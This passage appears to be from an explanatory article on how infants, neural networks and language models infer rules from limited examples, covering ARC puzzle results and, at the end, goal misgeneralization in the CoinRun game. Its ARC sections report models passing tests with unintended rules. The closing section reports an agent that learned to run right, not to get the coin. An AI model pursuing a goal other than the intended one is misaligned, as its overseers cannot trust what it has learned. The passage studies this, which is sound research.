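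Gerken also considers an older idea from linguistics, the Subset Principle, which says that a learner chooses the rule that allows the fewest sentences. A learner following it would choose the narrowest rule after a single example, whereas the size principle would give that rule only a small advantage. An experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, which Gerken cites, supports the size principle. Children who heard a new word for one Dalmatian might take it to mean either Dalmatians or dogs in general, but those who heard it for three different Dalmatians took it to mean Dalmatians.

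The size principle does not explain everything the infants did. It gives the rule "ends in di" no advantage over AAB, because both allow 16 strings if the first two syllables can each be le, wi, ji or de. It also favors a rule that lists the four strings on the diagonal over AAB by 256 to 1, the same advantage AAdi has over AAB for the column. Yet infants who heard the diagonal seemed to generalize to new syllables, so they must have had a prior against lists or been unable to remember one. A learner with no such prior would behave like o1-mini in the number game, which accepted little else when given the number 15.

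Because AAdi allows only some of the strings that AAB does, a single string such as wiwije rules out AAdi. Gerken's 2010 experiment tested whether infants respond to such distinguishing examples. Eighteen nine-month-olds heard the column for two minutes, but three of the last five strings came from the diagonal. Unlike the infants who had heard only the column, they then listened longer to the familiar pattern in entirely new syllables (p < 0.05). This time, the direct comparison between the two groups was significant. A control group that heard two minutes of Andean music followed by the same last five strings showed no significant preference, so the final strings were not enough by themselves.

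Three counterexamples changed what these infants learned, whereas eight out of 16 were not enough for text-davinci-002 in the experiments by Si and colleagues. But infants are not ideal learners either. In *Infant Learning is Influenced by Local Spurious Generalizations* (2016), 11-month-olds heard 24 words that all followed a rule about how their consonants related. A few of the words also shared a narrower pattern, such as containing both p and t. The infants showed no sign of learning the rule, even though most of the words contradicted the narrower pattern.

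### Trouble with the original result

The 1999 finding has not held up well in larger studies. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of the experiments with the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked for an average of 6.52 seconds when they heard the familiar pattern and 6.60 seconds for the other. The data were about three times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. Technical errors affected two of the laboratories, and Geambașu and colleagues suggest that the synthetic English syllables may have been too unfamiliar to Dutch infants. Neither problem seems able to explain why the two averages were so close.

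Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories, using new stimuli. They found strong evidence of no effect, and age made no significant difference. Of the 31 samples, 30 showed no evidence of rule learning. In a follow-up, *Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?*, researchers tested 86 of these infants twice, six months apart, and again found no evidence of rule learning.

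However, Geambașu and colleagues report that a 2019 analysis of 63 experiments found an overall effect, along with signs that researchers had left failed experiments unpublished. In *Neural entrainment to visual rules in infant and adult brain* (2026), infants saw ABA patterns instead of hearing them. Their brain responses grew with repeated exposure, and the growth correlated with how well they told the patterns apart. Looking times may also be a poor measure. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude from a decade of ManyBabies projects that infant methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot fix.

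The failed replications therefore remove most of the reason to be confident that seven-month-olds learn such rules in two minutes, but they do not show that infants cannot learn them. They also weaken the results of Gerken, who used the same method with groups of 16 or 18 infants, though she tested older infants on a different pair of patterns after failing to reproduce the 1999 result in a pilot with seven-month-olds. The mathematics of the size principle does not depend on these experiments.

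### Building the preference into attention

One proposed way to succeed where the recurrent network failed in 1999 is to use a *relational bottleneck*, which restricts a network to information about how items relate and excludes information about the items themselves. The *Abstractor*, a network design by Altabaa and colleagues, does this by changing how a transformer handles attention.

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention passes information between tokens. The network computes three more vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with another token's key by taking their *inner product*, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The first token then receives a weighted average of the values, in which a larger inner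 product gives the second token more weight. A transformer makes many such comparisons in parallel, each in its own *attention head*.

Suppose that the queries and keys are the tokens' own vectors, and that li is (1, 0), na is (0, 1), wo is (0.6, 0.8) and fe is (−0.8, 0.6). The inner product of li with itself is 1, as is that of wo with itself, while the inner products of li with na and of wo with fe are both 0. The inner product therefore measures sameness. Let the third token of each string attend to the two before it. If the network multiplies the inner products by 5 and applies softmax, the matching token gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 99.3%, of the weight.

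| String | Weight on first token | Weight on second token | Ordinary attention passes on | The Abstractor passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| li na li | 99.3% | 0.7% | Mostly the value of li | Mostly p₁ |
| wo fe wo | 99.3% | 0.7% | Mostly the value of wo | Mostly p₁ |
| li na na | 0.7% | 99.3% | Mostly the value of na | Mostly p₂ |

In ordinary attention, the values come from the tokens, so the output depends on which syllables are in the string. The Abstractor replaces these values with separate vectors that it learns in training, here p₁ for the first position and p₂ for the second. Its output is therefore the same for li na li and wo fe wo, and shows that the third token matches the first but not which syllable they share.

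This is a built-in relational prior. Research has found that such networks can learn abstract rules from relatively little data. But a network with only this output could not represent AAdi, because it could not recognize di. Given Gerken's column, it would have to learn AAB no matter how many strings ended in di, which would be a mistake under the size principle.

### A learned version in Llama3-70B

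Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in Llama3-70B, an open language model with ordinary attention, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each prompt contained two complete examples of ABA or ABB and an unfinished third. The examples used random English tokens, and no two examples in a prompt shared a token, so the prompts resembled Gerken's diagonal. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

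Yang and colleagues found a three-stage circuit. It is easiest to follow on a prompt with "li na li", "wo fe wo" and then "ba po".

- In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* attend from the last token of each example to the earlier token that matches it. They pass on mainly the matching token's place in the example. The last li and the last wo therefore get nearly the same label, which amounts to "A".
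- In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last token of each earlier example and predict that another A should come next.
- In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the token that plays the role of A in the unfinished example and copy it, which gives ba.

The early stage does roughly what the Abstractor's designers built in by hand, but here training produced it.

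Yang and colleagues located these heads by copying internal activity from one prompt into another. For instance, "li na li" and "na li li" both end in li, but li plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. Copying the activity at the last li shifted the model's answer toward the one that the other rule would give, which would not happen if that activity represented only the token. A small number of heads accounted for most of the effect. Disabling the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while the researchers had to disable almost all of the least involved heads in the same layers to get the same result.

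The symbolic induction heads are also distinct from ordinary *induction heads*, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Scores for the two kinds of head were almost uncorrelated across the model (r = 0.13), which makes it less likely that the model was only repeating familiar sequences.

However, the labels are not perfectly abstract, because the activity of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contains some information about which tokens are in the prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why the content of a problem can affect how well language models, like people, reason about it.

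The tokens in the experiment varied so much that no simpler rule about particular tokens fit the examples. The experiment shows that Llama can represent a relational rule under those conditions, but not which rule it would choose if every example also ended in di.

### What makes a network learn the relation

Ordinary transformers may still have some built-in help. Yang and colleagues point out that inner products are a ready-made measure of similarity, and that separate keys and values let an attention head use one kind of information to find another. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested whether networks need these features or whether the right training data is enough.

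They trained networks with the same 12-layer design as GPT-2 Small on prompts of only five tokens. After the ABA prompt li na li wo fe, the right answer is wo. After the ABB prompt li na na wo fe, it is fe. These syllables stand in for the real tokens, which were arbitrary labels redrawn for every prompt. The trained networks developed three heads that closely resembled Llama's symbol abstraction heads, but they lacked the other two kinds of head and applied the rule differently. They stored wo and fe in separate parts of their internal activity. Under ABA but not ABB, later layers rotated that activity so that the other token ended up where the network reads out its answer.

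Li and Webb's main measure is the *flip rate*, which shows whether a network has an abstract representation of the rule and uses it. They calculate it as follows:

1. They record the network's activity at the third token, where ABA and ABB first differ, for 1,000 prompts of each kind. They use the same tokens for both kinds.
2. They average the activity for each rule in every layer. Averaging removes most of what is specific to particular tokens.
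3. They subtract the ABA average from the ABB average, which leaves a difference that represents the change of rule.
4. They give the network a new ABA prompt and add this difference to its activity at the third token, in every layer at once. The tokens stay the same.
5. They check whether the network now gives the ABB answer. For li na li wo fe, that would be fe instead of wo.

They do the reverse for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the percentage of about 400 test prompts on which the network gives exactly the answer the opposite rule requires. A network can answer every ordinary prompt correctly and still have a flip rate of zero if its method depends on the particular tokens.

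Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways.

| What varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Number of tokens in the vocabulary | 100 | 5% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

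The least surprising result is that networks trained on few prompts memorized their training data and failed on new prompts, so they had not learned any general rule.

Accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum however strongly tokens were tied to roles. At the highest level, half of the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. Suppose li and wo are always A, and na and fe are always B. A model can still get the right answer by comparing the tokens in the example, but it can also get it without comparing them, by repeating the first new token if the example ends in li or wo and the second if it ends in na or fe. This second rule is unintended, but ordinary test prompts cannot expose it because it gives the right answers.

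Prompts with the roles reversed can distinguish the intended rule from the rule without a comparison. For "na li na fe wo", the intended answer is "fe", but the rule without a comparison gives "wo" because the example ends in "na". Li and Webb found that networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well on reversed prompts if their training had not tied tokens to roles, but failed if it had tied every token to a role.

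The failure is understandable. With 100 tokens, there are 94,109,400 ways to fill the four places in a prompt if any token can take either role, and 6,002,500 if half the tokens are reserved for each role. Each training prompt is therefore about 16 times as probable if the roles are fixed, and a learner that followed the size principle would soon conclude that they are. The training data don't show what to do if the roles change.

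### Low flip rates and good answers on reversed prompts

Networks with larger vocabularies did well on reversed prompts even when training had tied every token to a role. This seems to conflict with the near-zero flip rate under the same condition. Without an abstract representation of the rule, those networks should have failed.

The two results largely come from different networks. The flip rates that Li and Webb plot over training for this experiment are for networks with 100 tokens, which also did badly on reversed prompts. The good scores come from networks with more tokens, likely because the shortcut becomes harder to learn as the vocabulary grows. The shortcut requires learning each token's role separately, which means 100 facts for 100 tokens and 10,000 facts for 10,000 tokens, while a comparison works the same way for every token.

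Good answers on reversed prompts are also weaker evidence of an abstract rule than they appear. A network could fit all of the training prompts with another shortcut, which is to repeat whichever new token belongs to the same group as the last token of the example. Given na li na fe wo, this shortcut correctly gives fe, because fe and na are in the same group. A network could therefore answer every reversed prompt correctly without detecting that any token in the example was repeated.

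A large vocabulary may not fully prevent the flip rate from falling either. Li and Webb also trained networks with a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens to match names with attributes, so that "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" should be followed by "tall". When some tokens appeared only as names and the rest only as attributes, the corresponding flip rate fell from 100% to 44%.

With 100 tokens, two rules and no tokens tied to roles, the flip rate is 98% in one series of experiments and 5% in another, a discrepancy Li and Webb do not explain. When the flip rate is measured can make a large difference, because networks with small vocabularies first learned to answer correctly without an abstract rule, and their flip rates rose sharply only after much more training. But Li and Webb report measuring both series when accuracy first reached 95%. The drop to nearly zero is still striking, though the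 flip rate it started from is uncertain.

Both the number of rules and their length may have contributed to the rise from 5% to 95%. The two original rules have three tokens each, while the ten rules have five, as in ABABA and ABCBA.

### Removing attention

Li and Webb then modified the transformer, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The flip rate stayed at 100% when they made each token's query, key and value identical, and when they gave every position its own weights outside attention. Replacing the inner product with a small learned network reduced the flip rate to about 90% on average. Finally, they removed attention entirely and trained a *multilayer perceptron*, a network that takes in all the tokens at once and passes them through a series of layers. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, but it needed roughly 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000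 for the transformer.

Attention helps a network learn this rule faster but is not necessary for it. Li and Webb conclude that the variety of the data matters more than the design of the network, and their evidence is good for the features they removed. But even the plain network used the same vector for a token wherever it appeared, which makes repetitions easier to detect.

Network size matters too. With only 50 tokens, the standard network had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate. A much smaller one, with two layers and about half a million parameters, had a flip rate of 96% at the same stage. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the shortcut. If so, a designer can encourage an abstract rule by using a smaller network, without changing the data.

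The networks' results resemble those of Gerken's infants, who appeared to learn the broad rule from varied strings and a narrower one from strings that all contained di. But the networks' generalization test was easier in one respect, because their ordinary test prompts recombined tokens from the training vocabulary, while the infants heard new syllables.

The networks were also tiny compared with current language models, and the rules concerned only which tokens were identical. A network that learns to detect identity may not learn relations such as "successor" or "causes" from equally varied data. The networks reproduced only one of the three stages in Llama's circuit. Li and Webb suspect that the other two require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which one applies, but they have not tested this.

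### Names and roles in larger models

Two other 2026 studies look for abstract relations in full-sized language models, using richer tasks. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships that followed from them. The larger models answered reliably across most relationship types, including when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

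A model could store such a statement as an attribute, by marking Beth with "has mother Alice", or it could store a family structure with three roles and attach a name to each. To find out which, Qin and colleagues recorded a model's activity on a second prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". They then replaced the activity at the first "Beth" with the activity at the corresponding "Eve". If the model stored attributes, this should have carried over the fact that Eve's mother is Daisy. Instead, the model answered as if Eve had taken Beth's place in the original family, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter.

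The activity for a name in a role is approximately the sum of one vector for the name and another for the role. Subtracting the activity for "Beth as daughter" from that for "Beth as mother" should therefore give a vector that changes any other daughter's role to mother. Qin and colleagues calculated such differences from one set of names and used them to swap the roles of two people with other names. For most of the tasks and models, the answers then changed as if the two people had swapped roles.

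The resulting structure can be inconsistent. Qin and colleagues edited a small part of a model's stored information, and the model then answered that Alice's daughter was Beth but that Beth's mother was Daisy. The model uses different stored associations to go from a name to a role and from a role to a name, so the researchers could change one without changing the other.

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the familiar meanings of words conflict with the roles they play. QwQ-32B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, solved 96% of puzzles about stacking blocks. It solved only about a third when unrelated words replaced the names of the actions and conditions, such as "attack" for "pick up", even though the rules stayed the same.

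As the model reasoned, its internal activity for "attack" became more like its activity for the other words that replaced "pick up" in different versions of the puzzle. The similarity leveled off after about 7,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues then averaged the activity for each action over all the versions and inserted the averages early in new attempts. This improved accuracy more than inserting activity from a single version did, which suggests the model was using a representation of the action's role that did not depend on its name. But the average gain was modest, and in early layers even random noise helped, perhaps by weakening the words' usual meanings.

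Accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the usual meanings of the replacement words. The model could treat the words as mere labels, but it did this least well when their usual meanings suggested another set of relations, as with "plant" and "harvest". It did better when the words had little to do with each other. The study covers only one model and one kind of puzzle.

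## Grid puzzles solved by rules the designers did not intend

Solving letter puzzles requires knowing the alphabet, which people and language models learn in very different ways. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that need much less acquired knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and draw the output for a new grid, the *test input*. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colors, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

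Chollet also specified the priors a solver should have, choosing ones that psychologists think are innate in people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, describe them as ideas about objects, number, and basic geometry and spatial relations. A solver should also prefer a simple combination of these ideas to a complex one when both fit the examples. A solver with these priors should usually arrive at the rule the designer had in mind.

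### Scores in late 2026

AI systems now solve most of the grid puzzles. The best program in the 2024 competition solved about 54% of the private test puzzles in the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1. Soon afterward, a preliminary version of OpenAI's o3 reached 88% on another hidden set. On ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same kind, the winning score on the private set rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

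ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with small games without instructions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one that preserves its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier Astra model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

One successful method is to have a language model write programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several agents based on an open-source language model write and test programs for the hidden rule, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. Such tests can't distinguish between two rules that both fit the examples, so the entry's success probably also depends on preferences the model learned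 in training.

Programs that rely on hand-written priors have scored much lower. AlexNot, which Case and Danger present in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by pattern detectors based on Chollet's priors. It uses no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which are a different set from the leaderboard's, and cost a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle.

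### Removing the top and bottom objects

All these scores count correct grids, but they don't show which rule produced a grid. A typical ARC puzzle also combines several ideas, which makes the rule hard to study. In 2023, Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues created ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles that each focus on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". It has ten puzzles per concept and three test inputs per puzzle. Beger and colleagues count each test input as a task, for a total of 480.

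In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. People saw the grids as pictures, and one person wrote down that rule. The language models received the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each cell's color. Claude Sonnet 4 also found the intended rule, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their color, and remove the first two.

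To see how this can fit, suppose for simplicity that all the objects are the same size, so Gemini's rule depends only on the digits.

| Grid | Top object | Middle object | Bottom object | Intended rule leaves | Gemini's rule leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Blue (1) | Yellow (4) | Red (2) | Yellow | Yellow |
| Test input | Red (2) | Blue (1) | Green (3) | Blue | Green |

Both rules remove blue and red from the example. The test input is a distinguishing example, because Gemini's rule removes the middle object and keeps the bottom one. In the real puzzle, Gemini's rule also fitted all the examples but gave the wrong grid for the test input. The third model, o3, proposed removing all the smallest objects, but that rule did not fit the examples.

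A prior that favored relations over attributes would not have been enough to reject Gemini's rule, because "has a smaller digit than" is a relation, just as "has fewer cells than" is. The solver also has to treat the digits as arbitrary names, so that blue is different from red but not less than red. Someone looking at a picture doesn't face this problem, because they see colors instead of digits.

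Renumbering the colors would make the two rules give different answers. If blue became 4 and yellow became 1 in the example above, Gemini's rule would leave blue, while the intended rule would still leave yellow. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues suggest that models also rely too much on the usual numbering in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to return the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often and return the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. For a row coded 2 5 8, each digit occurs once and the second smallest is 5, also the middle digit. For 5 2 8, the rule would still return 5, while the intended answer is 2. Both rules gave the same answer on the actual test input, so Claude got full credit.

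### How often models and people used the intended rule

Beger and colleagues asked the three models for a rule and an output grid for each of the 480 tasks. They compared these with the rules and grids that Moskvichev and colleagues had collected from people online. The table shows the percentage of correct grids on a single attempt. The models used a medium amount of reasoning, and in some conditions they could also write and run Python code.

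| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | | | 73.0 | |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 did slightly better than people. Claude's score without Python would rise from 60.2% to 72.5% if grids in the wrong format counted.

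The researchers then classified the rules by hand as intended, correct but unintended, or incorrect. When four of them independently rated the same 192 rules, pairs of raters agreed 84.8% of the time on average. A model might not have used the rule it stated, but in the conditions the researchers checked, the stated rule matched the model's output grid more than 90% of the time.

In the text condition with Python, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. People more often described their rules with words such as "object" and "shape", while the models more often used words such as "cell", "row" and "value". Beger and colleagues call this comparison preliminary because they chose the words after reading the rules.

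The human figure is uncertain because the rules for about 19% of people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If those rules were like the rest, the human figure would be about 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. The second case is unlikely, but the true gap between people and o3 could be much smaller than 20 percentage points.

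The difference between pictures and digits is a bigger problem for the comparison. Nobody has tested whether people who see only digits would also start sorting them. Beger and colleagues reply that they are challenging the inference from high scores to human-like abstraction, which earlier studies drew from this same text format. Their results do undermine that inference, but they are weaker evidence that the models' priors differ from people's, because the text made some shortcuts easier to find than the pictures did.

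The models also don't have one fixed rule for each puzzle. Beger and colleagues ran 48 tasks three times, and a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of the cases they could compare, but the overall proportions stayed stable. Gemini's sorting rule is therefore just one of the rules it might have given. All three models are old by late 2026, and these proportions may not hold for current ones.

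### Other rules that happened to fit

Only some of the unintended rules rely on digits. In one puzzle, colored shapes overlap, and the solver has to identify the one at the bottom. Claude calculated each color's density, the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them, and chose the color with the lowest density. A shape underneath others is partly hidden, so it tends to have a low density. The rule fits the examples and would give the right answer for all the puzzle's test inputs. It would fail if the top shape were a thin outline.

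Some classifications are debatable. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues treat this rule as a substitute for the concept of containment, but it comes close to defining "outside", because a black cell is outside a closed outline exactly when a path of black cells connects it to the edge. The rule still isn't equivalent to the intended one, because it would leave the middle cell of a solid three-by-three magenta square magenta even if the whole square were outside, since that cell touches only magenta cells.

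In one puzzle, the intended rule was to extract one copy of a repeating pattern. o3 instead removed the background color, found the shortest repeating unit in each row, trimmed the rows, discarded empty ones and repeated the process vertically. This procedure worked on every example, but people would probably not describe the puzzle that way.

### The right rule and the wrong grid

With images, by contrast, accuracy understates how well the models found rules. Using Python, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of tasks but drew the right grid in only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

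The models often misread the picture, getting the grid's dimensions wrong, putting objects slightly out of place or confusing colors. Such errors affected about half of o3's answers and more than three quarters of Gemini's. A model can therefore understand the rule "remove the top and bottom objects" and still fail because it miscounted the rows.

The images also partly answer the objection about digits. Models can find intended rules without the text format, but they read the images too unreliably for a fair comparison with people. To learn which rules a model tends to use when there are no digits to sort, researchers would need one that reads the grids as reliably as people do.

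### Mistakes that many people share

People misgeneralize on these puzzles too. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 40 people under supervision and another 220 online. Participants had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each one whether they were right. On average, the supervised group solved about 90% of the puzzles and the online group about 80%.

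The online group's success rate on the first attempt ranged from 12.3% to 98.4% across puzzles. People often gave the same wrong answer. In one puzzle, the solver has to complete a rotational pattern by adding a red segment. On their first attempt, 54 people drew the correct grid, while 71 drew one of three common wrong ones. Most people who drew one of these four grids had therefore not found the designer's rule, although they had the human priors that ARC assumes.

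Ahn and colleagues attribute these shared errors to common inductive biases, which help people learn from few examples but sometimes mislead them. They recorded every change people made to a grid, and many of those who reached a common wrong answer went straight to it, as if following a definite rule. But the study does not establish how many of these rules fitted all the examples, and some participants may have overlooked a detail that contradicted their rule.

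These errors also show that the 7% figure for people is incomplete. Moskvichev and colleagues collected rules only for correct grids, so the figure excludes anyone whose unintended rule led to a wrong grid. The figures for the models have the same restriction, but nobody knows whether it excludes as many unintended rules for models as for people.

Practice did not improve the online participants' accuracy, which fell slightly over the session as they began drawing sooner. Each puzzle has a new rule, so solving one gives little information about the next, and two hours of feedback did not noticeably improve people's priors for this kind of puzzle.

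### Ten test inputs for each puzzle

One way to catch an incidental rule is to test it on more inputs. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator that builds puzzles from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, the layout might be a yellow rectangle surrounded by red dots, the selection "objects inside the rectangle" and the action "turn them green". They made 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept, and gave every puzzle three examples and ten test inputs. They reviewed all the puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples.

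Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight language models tested, drew 63.48% of the grids correctly. It got at least one test input right in 93.21% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%, so in about 70% of puzzles it got some inputs right and others wrong.

An incidental rule would produce that pattern, but so would carelessness. A solver that always found the intended rule but made a mistake on one grid in ten would get all ten grids right in only 35% of puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues did not classify the models' stated rules, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

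The researchers trained VARC, a network much smaller than the language models, from scratch on the puzzles' examples. With three examples per puzzle, it got all ten test inputs right in 2% of puzzles. With 24, it did so in 58.3%, far more than any of the language models did with three. The extra examples probably ruled out many of the incidental rules that fit the first three, but they also gave the network more training data.

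The models did much better on some concepts than others. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.27% on puzzles about the center of a grid and 73.40% on "above and below", but only 36.27% on "same and different" and 33.30% on counting. GPT-4 had similar trouble with the rule "the same color as another object" in the experiments on invented words. Comparing objects seems harder for these models than locating them, although Mondorf and colleagues note that their way of displaying counts may have been unusually confusing.

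### How the models group the puzzles

The designers sorted the puzzles by concept. To test whether models do the same, Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity just after it had read the third example of each puzzle. They then checked whether the activity for one puzzle was closer to the activity for another with the same concept label than to the activity for one with a different label. If the activity were unrelated to the labels, this would happen 50% of the time.

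| Label | How often the puzzle with the same label was closer |
|---|---|
| Action, such as recoloring or moving | 73.4% |
| Designers' concept | 64.5% |
| Layout of the grid | 62.5% |
| Way of selecting objects | 57.7% |

These figures come from the layer where grouping by action was strongest. When the researchers restricted the comparison to visually similar puzzles, the figure for actions fell only to 71.6%, so similar-looking grids do not fully explain the grouping.

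The model tends to put "recolor the objects inside the box" nearer to "recolor the objects above the line" than to "remove the objects inside the box". Sorting puzzles by action is a reasonable abstraction, though not mainly the one the designers used for their labels. Half of the designers' concepts are actions, such as copying or counting, so the two groupings overlap. Mondorf and colleagues note that they have not shown that the model relies on this grouping to solve puzzles.

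### Whether an unintended rule is an error

Beger and colleagues explicitly decline to call unintended rules incorrect if they fit every example. As with the letter puzzles, a solver who uses such a rule has made no logical mistake. The researchers welcome unfamiliar patterns in some settings, such as the study of protein sequences. But they worry that a system with rules unlike ours may generalize in ways we don't expect and give explanations we can't follow.

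How simple a rule is depends on the vocabulary used to state it. This complicates Chollet's preference for simplicity, which seems to offer a stricter standard by which o3's five-step procedure is a bad answer even though it works. A person sees objects at a glance and would find it tedious to sort them by an arbitrary number. In Python, sorting numbers takes a single built-in function, while finding the objects in a grid takes several lines of code. Gemini's rule may be fairly simple for a system that receives grids as digits, much as "grue" is simple for someone who grew up with the word. Anyone who calls the rule too complicated has already chosen the human vocabulary.

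The answer also depends on what the solver is for. If the only goal is to produce the right grids for a known set of test inputs, Claude's density rule is as good as the intended one. But the density rule is a defect that the test failed to detect if someone wants to use it on new pictures. The intended rule is then the one the designer would endorse for those pictures, and a solver can miss it even if it reads every example correctly.

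Not all failures by newer models come from following an unintended rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair and work backward from an output to an input. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five of these additional tests was 25 to 52 percentage points below its ordinary puzzle-solving score. Some of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test, since a model with an independent 85% chance on each would pass all five only 44% of the time.

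For some puzzles, a model's program gave the right output for every example and the original test input, but the model still got one of the other tests wrong. Its wrong answer matched its program's output only 21.1% of the time. In those cases, the model seems to have consistently applied an unintended rule. In the rest, it contradicted a rule it had written down correctly, which is an error by any standard.

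The researchers' answer key also depends on a choice among rules that fit the same examples. In one ARC puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid contains one gray cell, whose position determines the color of the whole row in the output. Two earlier projects wrote generators to produce more examples of this puzzle. One kept the grids at three by three, while the other allowed wider grids, divided them into three regions and colored each row according to the region that contained the gray cell. Both generators fit Chollet's examples. Beger, Yi and Mitchell used the first project's narrower versions of the puzzles because a solver would have little reason to infer the broader rules. When they checked the models' programs against the broader versions, accuracy fell to roughly 3%, although a program that fails on a wider grid does not contradict the original examples.

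## A coin always at the end of the level: goals learned from ambiguous rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an *agent* learns only from rewards, whereas someone solving a grid puzzle sees the right answer to every example. The agent acts in an environment and sometimes receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts its network so that it earns more. The designers hope the agent will come to pursue whatever they reward, but pursuing a different goal can earn exactly the same rewards.

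*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022, first released in 2021) demonstrated this with a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts on the left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. "Get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" therefore all earned full reward.

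The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the monsters, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain how a model can learn the wrong thing from its training.

The agent's network has an *actor* output, which chooses moves, and a *critic* output, which predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no significant difference to its predictions. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned "go right" and the critic "go to the wall", so two parts of the same system learned different unintended goals from the same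 rewards.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that the agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. The agent probably got moved coins only by bumping into them. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so it may have been weakly attracted to coins.

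### Keeping the skills but not the goal

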